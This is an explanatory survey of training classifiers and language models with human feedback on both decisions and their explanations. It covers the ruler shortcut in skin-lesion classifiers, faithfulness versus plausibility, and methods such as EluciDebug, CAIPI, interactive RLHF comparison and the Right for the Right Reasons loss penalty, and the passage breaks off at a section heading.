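# Training AI Systems on Human Feedback About Both Their Decisions and Their Explanations

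## What does it mean to train on feedback about both decisions and explanations?

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples with known answers. For instance, a developer gathers photographs of skin lesions, doctors supply a diagnosis for each, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the doctors' diagnoses. In human-in-the-loop training, people then repeatedly inspect the system's outputs, and their feedback is used to update it further. Usually they give feedback only on the decision. In a line of research that began around 2010, the system also explains its decision, and people give feedback on both. The explanation can be anything the system presents as the reason for its decision, such as highlighted pixels, a list of words, a rule, or written reasoning.

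A label gives a system only the correct answer, while a corrected explanation also gives it some of the reasoning behind that answer. Training on these corrections is meant to improve the system's decisions and make its explanations of them more accurate, but it can do one without the other.

### One cycle, with a ruler in the picture

Dermatologists often place a small ruler beside a lesion before they photograph it. They measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee explain in *CAMEO* (2026), so rulers appear more often beside cancers. The ruler is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made a very rough count in a popular public collection and found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones.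 The collection holds 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, so about 23% of the lesions with a ruler are malignant, against 10.5% of all lesions. The networks that Rieger and colleagues trained still relied on this weak clue. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines another skin-lesion classifier, which contains a unit that responds to the measurement scale bar and used that unit slightly more for melanoma.

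In one cycle of training, the classifier might receive a photograph of a melanoma with a ruler along the lower edge and output "melanoma". An explanation method then computes an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, and in this one the ruler is brighter than the lesion. A dermatologist serves as the critic, the person or program that judges whether a decision or an explanation is acceptable. She looks at the photograph, the diagnosis and the map, then accepts the diagnosis and rejects the explanation. She may also mark the ruler as irrelevant.

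The training procedure then updates the classifier. One way to do this is to penalize the classifier for any importance it places on the marked region, in addition to the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The cycle repeats with the next photograph.

The dermatologist's two judgements can combine in four ways. An explanation counts as right here if it gives a reason she would accept for the diagnosis.

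| | Explanation right (the lesion) | Explanation wrong (the ruler) |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | A melanoma, with the heat map on its ragged border. She has nothing to correct. | A melanoma, with the heat map on the ruler. The label needs no change; only feedback on the explanation registers a fault. |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | An odd-looking benign mole that the classifier calls melanoma, with the heat map on the mole. She corrects the label and has nothing to mark on the map. | A benign mole beside a ruler that the classifier calls melanoma. She can correct both. |

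Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, list only three of these combinations. They assume that a wrong prediction always comes with a wrong explanation, which leaves out the classifier that relies on the lesion and still misjudges it. This assumption seems too strong. An unusual mole can fool a doctor who is looking at the right thing, and a heat map would not reveal the same mistake in a classifier, because it shows only where the evidence lies. Heat maps have the same limitation when the diagnosis is correct. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), which studies such maps from melanoma classifiers, cautions that a map located on the lesion is not enough to justify believing that the classifier has learned anything clinically meaningful.

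A correct diagnosis based on the ruler is the case that motivates this approach. Feedback on labels misses it because the label penalty depends only on the output, so a classifier that uses the lesion and one that uses the ruler receive identical feedback on every image where their outputs agree. Teso and Kersting illustrate the problem with a toy dataset of 5 by 5 grids of coloured pixels. An image is positive if its four corners share a colour or if the three middle pixels of the top row differ in colour. Every image in the set satisfies both rules or neither, so no number of labels from it can show which rule a classifier has learned. A person who marks the corners as irrelevant gives immediate evidence on that question.

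In real photographs, though, some benign moles have rulers beside them. A classifier that relies on the ruler will get some of those wrong, so training on the labels does penalize the shortcut. In the networks of Rieger and colleagues, that penalty was not enough to prevent it. Accuracy on test images does little to reveal the shortcut if those images come from clinics with the same measuring habits. Attia and Mukherjee cite an extreme case in which a classifier that Bissoto and colleagues trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

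Feedback on explanations can miss shortcuts too. Rieger and colleagues tried to correct a different one in the same collection, coloured patches that appear in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones. They used a program to find the patches and penalised the network for relying on them. Afterwards the network gave the patches less importance, but the heat maps show that, like the uncorrected network, it still used the rulers, which nobody had marked.

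### Faithful and plausible explanations

So far we have assumed that the heat map is accurate. The dermatologist can approve or disapprove of the reason it gives, but she cannot see whether the classifier actually used that reason. Researchers therefore distinguish two properties. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

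Suppose a developer adds a second component to the skin classifier that writes a sentence of explanation, and trains that component on sentences written by dermatologists. For the melanoma with the ruler, it produces "irregular border and uneven colour". This is medically sensible and may well be true of the lesion, but the classifier used the ruler. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this kind of design, a text generator that learns from human explanations, and say that it does not guarantee faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. A heat map centred on the ruler is faithful but implausible to a doctor, and it is much more useful than the sentence because it exposes the fault.

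An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would find the maps that highlight content words more convincing, trust the output more when they saw them, and so perform better, even though neither kind of map reflects how the classifier decided. As a high-stakes example, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

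They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a problem for training on human feedback, because the dermatologist judges plausibility, using her knowledge of skin cancer. If the explanation depends closely on the classifier's own workings, training may have to reduce the classifier's use of the ruler to satisfy her. If the explanation comes from a loosely attached component, training can satisfy her by changing the sentence while the classifier still uses the ruler. Simulated feedback, which researchers compute from existing annotations instead of asking a live person, has the same problem. It typically rewards overlap with the regions or words that people have marked, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their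 Social Attribution* (2020) lists that overlap among the usual measures of plausibility.

Tests of faithfulness have to use the model itself. In one common test, researchers erase the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. If the classifier's confidence in melanoma stays the same after someone paints out the ruler, that is evidence against the faithfulness of a map centred on the ruler. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is doubtful for neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, since any explanation leaves out some of what it explains, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a range of indirect tests whose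 conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

### EluciDebug and the idea of explaining corrections back

The practice of correcting a system through its explanations began in a setting where there was little doubt that the explanations were faithful. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a learning system and its user should explain things to each other. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned the proposal into a working prototype, EluciDebug, an email program that sorts messages into folders. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) calls explanatory debugging the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning.

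EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest methods for sorting text. For each folder it computes a score:

Pr(folder) × Pr(word 1 | folder) × Pr(word 2 | folder) × …

The program scores each folder by starting with the folder's share of all the messages so far and multiplying by Pr(word | folder) once for each occurrence of a word in the new message. It then picks the folder with the highest score. To estimate Pr(word | folder), the program counts how often the word appears in that folder's messages and adds a small "virtual" count, normally 1, so that an unseen word does not reduce the whole product to zero.

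Users correct the classifier by changing its virtual counts. The program displays each word as a pair of bars, one per folder. Dragging a word's "hockey" bar upward raises its virtual count for that folder, as if the hockey folder had contained the word more often. When new messages arrive, the program rescales the virtual counts so that the correction does not fade as the real counts grow. Users can also add and delete words. A panel beside each message shows which words drove the prediction, how strongly, and how much folder size contributed. The panel displays the terms of the formula, so it could not easily differ from what the classifier does.

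Kulesza and colleagues based EluciDebug's design on two sets of principles, one for explanations and one for corrections. Explanations should be sound (true of the model) and complete (with nothing important left out), without overwhelming the user. These goals conflict. Presenting a neural network as a decision tree makes it easier to follow, but the explanation is no longer sound. An explanation is incomplete if it presents a model with 10,000 features as if it had ten. EluciDebug avoids the conflict by using a simple model that starts with only ten words. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them. The program should always act on corrections and show even small effects, for instance with an arrow and a note that confidence rose by 9%. Soundness is close to what later authors call faithfulness. Teso and colleagues think the principles apply to all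 later work in the field, and add that no general method yet satisfies all of them.

The user study had 77 participants, none of whom had programmed beyond an introductory course. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages. Both groups had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. They started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

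Participants then filled out a questionnaire about which topic a classifier would assign to each of twelve short messages, and why. A researcher who did not know which group each participant was in graded the reasons. EluciDebug users averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the control group averaged 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious tie to a topic, where the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. This is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because only the EluciDebug group had a word-weight display in front of them during the questionnaire, and some of the gap may reflect the ability to read it. Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right.

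Which group had the more accurate classifiers depended on which words the classifiers used. Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. With the limited word lists that participants worked with, EluciDebug users scored 0.85 and the control group 0.77. The EluciDebug users had labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 for the control group, and each of their actions improved the score about twice as much. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the control group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

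That second analysis used labels alone, so it mostly compares 182 labels with 47. An ordinary classifier with the full vocabulary, trained on the EluciDebug users' few labels, did about as well (0.87) as the word lists those users had spent half an hour tuning (0.85), though Kulesza and colleagues do not dwell on this. Correcting explanations looks like an efficient use of a small amount of feedback, but the study gives no reason to think that it beats plentiful labels. The word controls also seem to have discouraged labelling, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing. The study could not test whether feedback makes explanations more truthful, because its explanations accurately described the model from the start.

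### Explanatory interactive learning

A neural network has no short formula that can also serve as its explanation. Teso and Kersting extended the two-way exchange beyond simple models in an approach they named explanatory interactive learning. The system predicts a case's label and explains the prediction. The user corrects the label, the explanation or both where necessary, and the system learns from the corrections. The approach works with any classifier and any method that explains single predictions. Their implementation, CAIPI, turns each correction of an explanation into extra training examples.

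They generated the explanations with LIME, a method that runs the classifier on many variants of one input and fits a simple model to the results. A LIME explanation approximates the classifier's behavior without looking at its internals, and the approximation may be good or bad for a given input. Its soundness therefore has to be checked, whereas EluciDebug's explanations were sound by design.

EluciDebug's users chose which messages to correct, whereas CAIPI selects the cases itself, typically ones where the classifier is uncertain. The person giving feedback might therefore seldom see a confident diagnosis that relies on a ruler in the image.

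Teso and Kersting also tested how explanations affect trust. They showed 17 undergraduates three records of a program learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. The predictions were the same in all three. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. With heat maps that came to highlight the correct pixels, 65% believed it, and with maps that never did, 12% believed it. The sample was small, but the explanations alone made a large difference. A plausible map with no connection to the program would presumably have raised belief just as much. The students did not correct the program themselves. In their experiments on learning, Teso and Kersting used simulated feedback, which they assumed was correct and complete.

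### Training loops and approval of decisions in use

"Human in the loop" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. It often describes a person who reviews a finished system's decisions one at a time, such as a doctor who must approve each diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that this use of the phrase mostly serves to reassure. They accept that interactive learning contains a real loop, since the feedback returns to the model and changes it, but they write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". The dermatologist who corrected heat maps during training does not review the classifier's later diagnoses, and the classifier still contains any shortcut she failed to mark.

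Having a person review an AI's decisions does not always improve them. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to lose performance when the AI alone outperformed the humans. This evidence is about people reviewing outputs, so it does not directly show whether feedback improves a model in training. Success in training would also not show that people can catch the finished model's mistakes.

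Wilson and colleagues also say that systems with learning loops are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. This may be fair to the interactive classifiers they have in mind, but it describes language models poorly, since companies train those on human judgements and then release them to the public. Their practical advice applies to both. They recommend asking whether the human acts during training or during use and, if during use, what evidence there is that the human has any effect.

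## What kinds of feedback can people give, and what does each tell the system?

Besides correcting a classifier's label or marking a heat map, people can approve an explanation, pick the better of two, correct a named concept, edit a rule, point to a bad training example, or write down what is wrong. These kinds of feedback differ in how much a person can express and in how the system can use it.

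There are four main ways to build feedback into a system. The developer can add or change training examples and train the model again. The developer can also add a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, to penalize whatever the person objected to. A third option is a hard constraint, which rules something out altogether. FIND, a tool for text classifiers that Teso and colleagues describe, works this way. It shows a word cloud for each internal feature the network has learned, and the user switches off features that are irrelevant to the task. Finally, a person can edit the model directly, as EluciDebug's users did when they dragged its word bars.

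| Channel | What the person sees and does | What information passes | How the system absorbs it | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a label | Sees a case and the decision; supplies the right answer | The right answer for one case | New data | Knowledge of the subject |
| Accepting or rejecting | Sees a decision and its explanation; approves or disapproves | A yes or no, without the reason | New data, often for the component that produces explanations | Subject knowledge to judge the reason; very little to say whether it helped |
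| Ranking two explanations | Sees two explanations; picks the better one | Which is better, but not why or by how much | New data for a model of people's preferences, whose scores then guide training | Enough knowledge to compare them |
| Marking input parts | Sees highlighted pixels or words; marks those that should or should not count | Where the evidence lies in one case | New data with the marked parts altered, or an extra loss term | Subject knowledge, and time for detailed marking |
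| Correcting a concept | Sees named concepts and their weights; changes the wrong ones | Which concepts are present, or which should count | Extra loss term, or a direct edit | Subject knowledge that fits the system's vocabulary |
| Editing a weight or rule | Sees part of the decision procedure; changes a number or a clause | A change for every case that the weight or rule covers | Direct edit, hard constraint, or new data that follows the rule | Subject knowledge and some grasp of the model |
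| Pointing to a misleading training example | Sees past examples that supported a decision; relabels them or judges their influence | Which past cases led the system astray | New data, with corrected labels or extra variants | Subject knowledge and skill in comparing cases |
| Written criticism | Sees a decision and its explanation; writes what is wrong | Potentially anything, including exceptions | Software converts the text into rules, labels or instructions | Subject knowledge; the conversion needs engineering |

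Accepting or rejecting is the kind of feedback whose meaning is least clear, although it looks like the simplest after labelling. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Talking Back* that an expert who rejects an explanation may mean that the output is right but the reason is wrong, while a novice who accepts one may mean only that it was helpful. They treat both responses as feedback for the method that generates explanations, assuming that the method already describes the model correctly. Feedback used this way would change the system's explanations but not its classifier.

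Dix and colleagues also suggest asking people for more detail than a mark gives. A doctor might give a raised white blood cell count a weight of 0.8 in her diagnosis, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. A system could compare these weights directly with its own. They propose this design without testing it in an experiment, and it assumes that doctors know how they weigh evidence.

### The lesion classifier through five channels

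Suppose the skin-lesion classifier labels a benign mole as melanoma because there is a ruler beside it. Besides correcting the label, the dermatologist could give five other kinds of feedback that address the classifier's reliance on the ruler more directly.

If she can mark the picture, she paints over the ruler. This tells the system that these pixels should not count in this photograph, and training has to generalize from many such marks to rulers elsewhere. The mark also excludes too much, because the ruler shows how wide the lesion is, and dermatologists consider width. She has no way to mark the ruler as evidence of size but not as evidence that a colleague was worried. Marking the lesion as relevant is not much more precise, because the mark could refer to its border, its colour or its size. Teso and colleagues give a similar example, in which a heat map highlights a red sports car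 but doesn't show whether the model responded to a car, a sports car or the colour red.

Some classifiers first detect named concepts and then compute the diagnosis from them. The dermatologist might see "irregular border", "wide lesion" and "ruler present", each with a weight, and set the ruler's weight to zero while keeping the weight for width. That correction applies to every photograph in which the concept appears, so she may need to make only a few corrections. But she can correct only the concepts on the list. If nobody thought to include rulers, the detector for "irregular border" might respond partly to ruler markings, and she couldn't tell that from its name. A system can also ask about the concepts while it is learning them. Teso and colleagues describe one by Lage and Doshi-Velez that asks questions a doctor can answer without knowing any machine learning, such as whether the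 drug lorazepam contributes to the concept "depression".

A rule would let her state the exception more exactly. Suppose the screen displays "melanoma if a ruler is present and the lesion is wider than 6 mm". If she deletes the first condition, she can predict fairly well which diagnoses will change. But a neural network contains no such rule. A program fitted the rule to approximate the network's behaviour, so editing the rule doesn't change the network. Teso and colleagues describe two workarounds. Daly and colleagues store the edits in a layer on top of the unchanged model. This works as a stopgap, but the results get worse once the edited rules differ too much from the model's behaviour. FROTE, by Alkan and colleagues, can handle larger differences because it generates artificial examples that follow the edited rules and trains the model on them. With either method, someone has to resolve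 any contradictions between rules written by different experts.

Another channel shows her the earlier photographs that pushed the classifier most strongly towards melanoma. If one of them is a benign mole that someone labelled as cancer, she can fix the label, and no other channel lets her report that error as precisely. But the ruler problem can arise entirely from correctly labelled melanomas that happen to have rulers beside them, and relabelling those photographs would make their labels wrong. She could ask the system to rely on them less, but then it would also learn less from the melanomas' borders and colours.

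She could write, "use the ruler to judge size, but ignore the fact that someone put it there". A conventional image classifier cannot train on that sentence until something translates it. ALICE, another system in Teso and colleagues' overview, picks pairs of classes that the model confuses and prompts a person to describe in words how they differ. It then converts the description into rules and changes the structure of the model to use them. Language models make it easier to collect written reasons. Dix and colleagues imagine a teacher who prefers one of two generated explanations because its vocabulary suits her pupils. They think the main difficulty is getting such comments into the system's memory and learning process.

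### Correcting the examples behind a decision

A developer could measure how much one training example contributed to a decision by removing the example, retraining the model and seeing what changes, but this is far too slow for a large model with many examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The estimate combines the direction in which the example pulls the model's parameters, the direction they would have to move to change the decision, and a correction for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Computing that correction requires inverting a very large matrix, the Hessian. Teso and colleagues warn that the estimates can be sensitive to noise and to the model's complexity, so the examples a person sees may not be the ones that mattered most.

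HILDIF, which Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni introduced in 2021, uses a fast version of this estimate to debug models of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It finds the training examples that most supported a given prediction, and a person judges whether each should have that much influence. The program then swaps words for synonyms in the examples the person considers relevant, and trains the model on these variants as well. This gives the relevant examples more weight while leaving the others in the training set.

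CINCER, presented in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021), lets people correct wrong labels while they are still labelling. Suppose the dermatologist labels a new photograph "benign" but the model predicts melanoma with high confidence. She may have made a mistake, or the model may be wrong because an earlier photograph was mislabelled. CINCER flags her label and shows her an earlier example that supports the flag, and she can relabel the new photograph, the old one or both. The example explains why CINCER flagged the label rather than why the model predicted melanoma. Without it, she would know only that her label conflicted with the prediction, and she might change the label even if it was correct.

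Dix and colleagues propose letting the person answer such a challenge with a reason, for example that some property is much larger in the new case than in the old one. They warn against storing this reason as two separate explanations, one for each case. A comparison leaves out the features the two cases share, which may matter just as much to the diagnosis.

*InfFeed* (2024) replaces the human annotator with a "pseudo-annotator" that uses influence functions to adjust labels. This saves labour, but the corrections depend on a model trained on the same doubtful labels.

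### Who chooses the cases

Feedback can correct only the cases that someone reviews. CINCER picks cases where its prediction differs from the label. CAIPI picks cases where its prediction is uncertain, which can leave confident mistakes unreviewed. When the person chooses the cases, as with EluciDebug, she can look for such mistakes, but only if she has some overview of what the system does. Teso and colleagues add that even when each explanation is faithful, the explanations together can make the model look better than it is if they do not cover the whole range of its behaviour. In 2022 they knew of no work on deciding when to ask for a corrected explanation as well as a label, even though marking pixels takes much more effort than naming a diagnosis.

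Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when people get both an overview and a choice. Their subject is the training of agents, here simulated robots. In the standard method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm decides which clips to pair. The choices train a reward model, which assigns each behaviour a score r so that preferred behaviours score higher. In the usual formulation, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

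P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The agent then trains to reach high scores. Even learning to walk forward takes more than 700 comparisons, and the choice of comparisons matters. At first, a robot mostly falls over. If people only rank standing above lying down, it will learn to stand still. They also need to rank crawling forward above lying still.

Kompatscher and colleagues' dashboard has two linked views. One is a circular chart of all the sampled behaviours, which an algorithm grouped by similarity at several levels of detail. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which three copies of the reward model disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made. The chart omits the predicted scores to avoid swaying the user. Clicking a branch sends a group of clips to the second view, where the user sets two groups side by side, moves any clip that doesn't belong,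 and picks the better group. A choice between groups of five and eight clips produces eight training pairs. Using all forty possible pairs often left the agents stuck with mediocre behaviour.

### What the 60% measures

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tried both the dashboard and the standard method, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each. The task was to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. On the simulator's own reward function, a rule that scores how well the robot does this task, robots trained with the dashboard averaged 1,043, which was 60.9% higher than the 648 averaged by the others. The dashboard produced the better robot in seven of the ten comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues say that the sample was too small to claim statistical significance.

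Aalto University's news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* describes the study as improving "a popular method for fine-tuning AI models by 60%". That figure comes from the average score of one simulated robot on one task, whose goal the researchers had given to the participants. The robots offered no explanations, so the study concerns feedback on behaviour alone. It also cannot separate the effect of choosing one's own comparisons from the effects of the overview and the grouping. Participants followed the algorithm's suggestions about two-thirds of the time, as instructed. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the dashboard, but this doesn't mean they made 86.7% more judgements, since each choice between groups counts as several preferences. Their error rate was slightly lower with the dashboard, 10.8% against 12.8%, and they found it harder to use.

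A larger figure in the same paper, 69.34%, comes from simulated users on six tasks. It seems to be a difference on a rescaled score, not a relative gain, because the gaps between the three methods under test add up exactly (41.3 + 28.04 = 69.34). When every method had the same number of preferences, agents trained by simulated users who chose their own groups scored 0.92 on average, compared with about zero when the users accepted the algorithm's groups and 0.58 with standard pairs. The difference between 0.92 and 0.58 was not significant. The simulated users also chose their groups by looking up the true scores, which no real person could do, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what human choice could add. Kompatscher and colleagues expect their chart to work best with fewer than 200 behaviours at a time, and doubt that it would extend to language models.

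### A protocol for agents that predict and explain

In most of these channels, the person corrects the machine and the machine cannot reply. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a symmetrical exchange in which a human and a machine discuss one case, and either may lead the other to revise its prediction or explanation. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The agent that receives a message compares the prediction and explanation with its own, then chooses one of four tags for its reply.

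| Reply | Condition | Effect on the replying agent's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify | It agrees with both the prediction and the explanation | None |
| Revise | It disagrees with exactly one of them, but after learning from the message it agrees with both | It adopts the new view |
| Refute | It disagrees with exactly one of them, and learning from the message does not bring it to agree with both | It may change, but not into agreement |
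| Reject | It disagrees with both | None |

Suppose the classifier correctly diagnoses melanoma but gives the ruler as its reason. The dermatologist refutes this and sends her own reason, the ragged border. If the classifier can learn to give the same diagnosis for that reason, it replies with "revise", and she ratifies. Now suppose it misdiagnoses a mole because of the ruler. She disagrees with both the diagnosis and the reason, so she has to reject. If the two sides judge agreement in the same way, a rejection can lead only to another rejection or to the end of the session. This is awkward for a teaching protocol, because the classifier cannot revise during the exchange when it has most to learn.

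Baskar and colleagues call a session intelligible for an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. They don't count a session of only refutations, because the tag alone doesn't show whether an agent that refutes a mathematical proof found a mistake in it or couldn't follow it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a later account of the protocol, instead interprets a refutation as a sign that the agent understood the reasoning and found it wrong. The protocol doesn't test whether explanations are faithful, so two agents can ratify each other's unfaithful explanations.

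Their evidence comes from earlier projects, whose records they translated into the protocol's terms. In one, a radiologist assessed a program's Covid diagnoses and explanations for 30 chest X-rays. They counted 17 cases that the radiologist ratified, 11 refuted and 2 rejected. Four of the 21 correct diagnoses came with an incomplete or incorrect explanation, which feedback on the diagnosis alone would have missed. The program had no way to revise its model in response to the radiologist's feedback.

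PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s for interpreting chemical pathology reports, displayed the rules behind each conclusion. When a pathologist disagreed, it changed or added a rule to fit the correction. It began with about 200 rules. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming skills expanded it to 950, and its conclusion and explanation were both right about 92% of the time. A commercial successor was still interpreting some 8,000 reports a day in 2022. This is strong evidence that a domain expert can build a working system by correcting its explanations. But the explanation in PEIRS was the sequence of rules that produced the conclusion, so correcting one automatically corrected the other.

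Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried the protocol with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Corrections went into the model's prompt, so they could affect its later answers in a session without retraining it. In 20 X-ray sessions, a database of expert reports stood in for the radiologist and a second language model judged whether explanations agreed; 19 sessions were intelligible to both sides. The model also proposed ways to synthesize 20 drug molecules, and 19 sessions with one chemist and 17 with another were intelligible to both sides. These rates were high partly because Mestha and colleagues allowed rejections only after a minimum number of messages. Otherwise, a single early rejection would have made a session unintelligible.

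The corrections also went almost entirely one way. The database could not be revised, and no chemist's session reached agreement through a change of mind. In an earlier set of drug sessions with a chemist from the research team, 8 of 20 ended in immediate agreement and another 7 reached agreement after some refuting and revising, so the model did respond to criticism.

It is less clear whether the model's answers improved. They got better with longer exchanges in the sessions where the model accepted a revision only if it raised accuracy on a separate set of cases. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues found that in those sessions the model could treat a correction as intelligible and revise its answer without performing any better.

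## How does correcting an explanation change an image or text classifier?

When the dermatologist paints over a ruler, she creates a mask, which records the pixels she marked. The training procedure then has to use the mask to change the classifier. A method from 2017 uses the mask to compute a penalty, and a method from 2018 uses it to make altered copies of the photograph. Researchers still use both. For example, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) applied them separately and together to classifiers that label people in photographs as male or female.

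### A penalty for relying on marked features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the penalty. They explain each prediction with its input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input feature changed very slightly. In an image, the largest gradients show the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Their loss adds three terms:

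loss = Σ −log p(correct label) + λ1 Σ (A × g)² + λ2 Σ θ²

The term Σ −log p(correct label) is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong answers. Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of each training example. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The term λ1 Σ (A × g)² penalizes wrong reasons. A is the mask, with a 1 for each feature that someone marked as irrelevant in that example and a 0 for the rest. The gradient g is how much the log-probabilities, summed over all possible labels, change in response to each feature. Multiplying by A leaves only the marked features, so the penalty does not restrict how the network uses the rest of the image. Because of the squaring, a marked feature, such as a ruler, adds as much to the penalty when it lowers the summed log-probability as when it raises it.

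The term λ2 Σ θ² is weight regularization, a common penalty on large values of the network's parameters θ. The developer chooses the constants λ1 and λ2, which set the strength of the two added penalties.

People don't have to mark every image. An unmarked image has an empty mask, so it adds nothing to the penalty on reasons, and training uses its label as usual. Masks can differ between images, which helps when a feature is relevant in some images but not in others. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize reliance on the marked features rather than delete them because people's marks can be imprecise.

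Training has to recompute the explanations at every step, so they need to be quick to compute. Ross and colleagues timed input gradients against LIME, the method CAIPI uses for its explanations. For a small image of a digit, LIME took 1.54 seconds and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

### Two features that labels cannot separate

Suppose that a skin classifier receives only two features. The lesion feature is +1 if the lesion looks cancerous and −1 if it looks harmless. The ruler feature is +1 if the photograph contains a ruler and −1 if it does not. In the training photographs the two always coincide, so every melanoma is (1, 1) and every benign mole is (−1, −1). A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability of melanoma:

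p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

On these training photographs, the score z depends only on the sum of the two weights. If the weights add up to 6, every melanoma gets a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998, no matter how the model divides the 6 between lesion and ruler.

| | Weights 3 (lesion) and 3 (ruler) | Weights 6 (lesion) and 0 (ruler) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for a training melanoma (1, 1) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
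| Probability for a melanoma without a ruler (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability for a benign mole with a ruler (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Penalty on the ruler per marked training photograph, before λ1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Weight regularization, before λ2 | 18 | 36 |

Suppose that training on labels ends with a weight of 3 on the lesion and 3 on the ruler. A melanoma without a ruler then scores 3 − 3 = 0, which gives it a probability of 0.5. The dermatologist marks the ruler as irrelevant. The gradient g for the ruler equals the ruler's weight times (1 − 2p), which is about −3 on a training melanoma, and squaring it gives a penalty of 8.9. Shifting all the weight to the lesion removes the penalty without changing the cross-entropy. If the penalty is strong and the total weight stays at 6, training changes the weights to 6 and 0, and the probability for the melanoma without a ruler rises to about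 0.998.

The labels could not choose between these two models, because both fit every training photograph equally well. The feedback on the explanation could.

Weight regularization has the opposite effect in this example. The sum of squared weights it penalizes is 3² + 3² = 18 for the divided weights and 6² = 36 for the concentrated ones, so without the dermatologist's mark, training would favour the model that relies on the ruler. The penalty on reasons has to outweigh this difference, and would do so easily with the constants that Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, 1,000 for λ1 and 0.0001 for λ2.

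The example also suggests why they penalize the gradient of the log-probability, which worked best in their experiments. When the weights are 3 and 3, the probability is 0.998 and has almost no room to rise, so its gradient with respect to the ruler is only about 0.007. Penalizing that gradient would have little effect, even though the model depends heavily on the ruler.

A classifier of real photographs is harder to correct, because a ruler covers many pixels and no single weight controls its influence. Input gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes to the input. A network might respond strongly to a whole ruler but hardly react when one of the ruler's pixels gets slightly brighter. The penalty would then be low even though removing the ruler would change the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", but also describe them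 as first-order approximations and note that they can be zero far from the boundary between two labels.

### The first tests of the penalty

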